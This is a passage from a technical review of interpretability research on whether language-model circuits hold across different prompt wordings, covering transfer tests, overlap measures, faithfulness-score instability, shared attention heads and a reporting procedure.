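The mixed circuit performed at least as well on each task as the circuit for that task, although neither single-task circuit worked on the other task. Nearly all of the mixed circuit's connections came from the single-task circuits: 28 percent appeared in both, 15 percent only in the addition circuit and 55 percent only in the boxes circuit. The mixed circuit alone does not show that it has more than one source, and the same is true of causal traces that average recall with guesses.

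Rai and colleagues then looked for the same problem within single tasks. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the sentence structure, the complexity or the kind of items. For each variant, they used 600 prompts to find a circuit and 200 others to test it. They also tested circuits on other variants, and counted a transfer as a failure only if the circuit scored worse than the variant's own circuit by more than sampling noise could explain. Across 136 pairs of variants in three models, circuits transferred in both directions for 43 pairs, in only one direction for 86 and in neither for 7.

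These totals don't give a general failure rate for paraphrases, because the boxes task supplied 101 of the 136 pairs and some of its variants differ only in which item the question asks about. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the circuit for the first item had a faithfulness of 0.93 on prompts about that item but only 0.27 on prompts about the eighth. In the indirect-object task, 3 of 21 pairs transferred in both directions, compared with all 9 in the repeated-sequence task. Transfer in only one direction can also have a harmless explanation. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a circuit for adding three numbers worked on sums of two numbers, but a circuit for adding two numbers failed on sums of three, probably because the longer sum needs additional steps.

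The rule for counting failures may even overstate how often circuits transfer. Only scores that are too low count as failures, so a circuit that overshoots would pass. The original indirect-object circuit scored 2.59 when "Mary" occurred three times, which would count as a success under this rule.

Overlap was a poor predictor of transfer. The median Jaccard index was 0.54 for pairs that transferred in both directions, 0.55 for those that transferred in only one, and 0.45 for those that transferred in neither. All three are far above the value of about 0.03 expected for two random selections of 5 percent of the connections. A circuit can evidently share many connections with another and still lack essential ones.

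Rai and colleagues suggest clustering prompts whose important connections are similar before averaging their scores, then finding a circuit for each cluster. This method largely separated the variants in the seven pairs that had failed in both directions. For the other pairs, the circuits from these clusters were not consistently more distinct than those from random groups. Researchers can use the clusters to identify where wordings might differ, but they still have to test the difference.

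### Models with fewer connections

One possible remedy is to train models that have less room for separate circuits. Training a sparse model forces most of its weights to zero, and earlier work found that such models have smaller circuits. Wu and colleagues asked whether the circuits are smaller because the model uses one circuit for all templates. The available sparse models were built for code, so the researchers used two Python tasks: closing a piece of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, and predicting what follows "else" or "elif".

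The sparse models still used different circuits for different templates. As the models became sparser, the overlap between templates rose substantially, but the overlap between the two unrelated tasks, which served as a control, also rose, to about the level found between templates of the quotation-mark task. A model with fewer working connections has to reuse more of them for everything, so the higher overlap between templates could come from this reuse rather than from merged circuits. Wu and colleagues left open which explanation is right.

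### Very poor scores when the effect is small

Faithfulness can also vary greatly between prompts that share a template. In one example from Wu and colleagues, most prompts had a low $|1 - F|$, the distance from a perfect score, but one reached 20. For that prompt, a circuit of 31 connections had a distance of 0.27, while some larger circuits had distances around 80, even though adding connections should normally make a circuit more like the full model.

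This happens because the formula's denominator is close to zero when the clean and corrupted prompts have almost the same effect on the model, so a small error produces a very large score. The figures below are invented, and effects are measured as changes in probability.

| Prompt | Effect in the full model | Effect in the circuit | Difference | Faithfulness | Distance from 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
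| Weak effect | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 21 | 20 |
| Strong effect | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The circuit matches the model more closely on the first prompt, yet its score there is forty times as far from 1. Wu and colleagues found this pattern in their data, where the worst scores came from prompts with very small effects, while the plain difference between circuit and model tended to be larger for prompts with large effects.

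A small denominator makes an error look large, but circuits also captured a smaller share of the total effect when that effect was weak. Wu and colleagues found that a few important connections contribute much more when a prompt has a strong effect, while the many minor ones change little. When the effect is weak, the contributions are spread more evenly, so a circuit of fixed size leaves out a larger share. They call this pattern selective contribution scaling and consider the resulting variation largely harmless. They seem right that such a circuit shouldn't be called a complete failure, but it still leaves out more of what matters to a researcher who wants to explain the prompts with weak effects.

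Averaging the faithfulness scores of individual prompts is therefore risky. In the table, the average is 10.75. Adding up the effects first gives $(0.21 + 0.30)/(0.01 + 0.60) = 0.84$, which is more stable but hides that the circuit overshoots on one prompt and undershoots on the other. Reporting the average size of the difference alongside the combined ratio avoids both problems.

### Heads that instructions and examples share

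Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, found much more in common between prompts. They compared instructions, such as "The capital city of Japan is", with examples, such as "England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:". When Llama-3.1-8B gave the opposites of the same set of words, its accuracy varied up to fourfold between prompts.

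They applied the logit lens to the output of individual attention heads and found some that produced words describing the task rather than the answer. In the prompt about Japan, for example, one head's output decoded to "cities". They counted a head as describing the task for one kind of prompt if, in at least 10 percent of those prompts, at least one of its ten highest-ranked tokens was on a prepared list of suitable words. Across 17 tasks in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, instructions and examples shared an average of 73 percent of these heads.

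The team also tested whether the shared heads serve the same function with instructions as with examples. They averaged the heads' activations over many prompts, inserted a strengthened version into runs on bare prompts such as "Japan:", and checked whether the model now named the capital. Activations from instructions and from examples improved accuracy by similar amounts, but activations from a related task, naming Japan's currency, did not. This is stronger evidence of reuse than the count of shared heads, because it shows that the two sources are interchangeable. The heads accounted for 10 to 90 percent of performance, depending on the task.

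The same heads may also explain some of the difference in accuracy. They were more active in prompts that the model answered correctly, and strengthening them corrected some of its wrong answers. Misleading examples weakened them. After "Siri: Apple; Hwasong-6: North Korea; Bluesmobile:", the model answered "America" instead of the car's maker, Dodge. North Korea is both the maker of the Hwasong-6 missile and the country it comes from, and the example made heads that describe countries more active.

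The 73 percent figure covers only heads that the model used in prompts it answered correctly and that produced recognisable words. Both conditions probably favour agreement. Yang and colleagues also note that earlier work on function vectors, another way models represent a task, found mostly different heads for instructions and examples. Their result shows that two kinds of prompt can share an important part of the computation, but other parts may differ.

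### Whether the findings conflict

The studies count different things and change the prompts in different ways.

| Study | What it compares | What changes in the prompt | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nainani and colleagues | Components and connections | Extra mentions of a name | All components reused, with 10 or 20 new connections |
| Franco and colleagues | Signals between components | Name order, wording, language | Distinct clusters, with many shared components |
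| Rai and colleagues | Connections and faithfulness | Structure, complexity, kind of item | 43 of 136 pairs transfer in both directions |
| Wu and colleagues | Connections | Sentence structure | Two groups with almost no overlap |
| Yang and colleagues | Heads that describe the task | Instructions or examples | 73 percent of these heads shared |

Two circuits can contain the same heads but share no connections. Suppose one circuit links head A to head C and head B to head D, while another links A to D and B to C. Their overlap is 100% when measured by heads and 0% when measured by connections. Together, these figures suggest that the model combines the same heads in different ways.

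The percentages also use different scales, which makes the results look further apart than they are. If two equally large sets each share 73 percent of their heads with the other, their Jaccard index is $0.73/(2 - 0.73)$, or 0.57. This is close to the median of 0.54 that Rai and colleagues found for connections when circuits transferred in both directions, although heads and connections are not directly comparable.

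Much of the apparent conflict therefore disappears. Models often reuse components across prompts, but the connections between those components, the signals they receive and the strength of their activity can all vary. The clearest case is the name-mover head that received different signals for the two name orders. The fourfold difference in accuracy also shows that sharing many heads doesn't guarantee similar behaviour.

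The near-zero overlap between the two groups of agreement circuits is harder to reconcile with the high reuse in the indirect-object task, because both results concern connections in GPT-2 small. The most likely reason is that the prompts changed by different amounts. Nainani and colleagues added a short sentence and left the rest in place, whereas some of the agreement templates move the decisive word to a different position. Nainani and colleagues also averaged over prompts with both name orders, so a difference between the orders would not have appeared as two separate circuits. Applying one method to both sets of changes would show how much the size of the change and the averaging each matter.

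### Reporting a finding across wordings

Suppose a researcher wants to claim that a certain circuit carries information about a landmark's city to the end of the prompt. The following procedure would show how broadly the claim holds.

1. Write at least eight or ten templates before looking at any internal results. Some should make small changes, such as "is located in the city of" and "stands in the city of". Others should change the order, as in "The city that is home to the Eiffel Tower is". Use the same landmarks in all of them and report the model's accuracy for each.
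2. Set several templates aside, including at least one with a different structure. Testing on new landmarks in a familiar template shows only that the circuit works for other landmarks.
3. Find a circuit for each remaining template separately, keeping the same number of connections. Split each template's prompts in half and compare the two circuits, which shows how much overlap to expect when the wording is the same. Compare them with a circuit for an unrelated task as well, to find out how much overlap the model produces anyway.
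4. Test each circuit on the other templates, in both directions. Average the scores only for templates whose circuits work on one another, and report any others as separate groups. Treat faithfulness well above 1 as a failure too.
5. Test the final circuit on the templates set aside, and report the full model's effect next to each faithfulness score so that readers can see when the denominator is small.
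6. Calculate intervals that allow for the choice of templates as well as the choice of landmarks.

The last step matters because a thousand prompts from five templates contain much less information about wording than the number suggests. If each of $S$ subjects appears in each of $T$ templates, the variance of the average score is approximately

$$\frac{\sigma_T^2}{T} + \frac{\sigma_S^2}{S} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{TS}$$

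where $\sigma_T^2$ is the variance between templates, $\sigma_S^2$ is the variance between subjects, and $\sigma_e^2$ is the variation that remains. Adding subjects reduces the last two terms but leaves the first unchanged.

In an invented example, the researcher tests each of 200 landmarks in five templates that were not used to find the circuit. Average faithfulness in the five templates is 0.90, 0.88, 0.85, 0.82 and 0.30, for an overall average of 0.75. If the standard deviation across all 1,000 prompts is 0.30 and the researcher treats them as independent, the 95 percent interval runs from about 0.73 to 0.77. If the researcher treats the five templates as the sample, it runs from about 0.44 to 1.06. Even this wider interval is rough, because there are only five templates and one is very different from the rest, so the researcher should report the five template averages next to it.

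If the low score came from "The city that is home to the Eiffel Tower is", the researcher could report that the circuit accounted for most of the model's preference in four templates that name the landmark first, but less than a third in one that names it last. Testing more templates that name the landmark last would show whether the low score is due to the order or only to that particular sentence.
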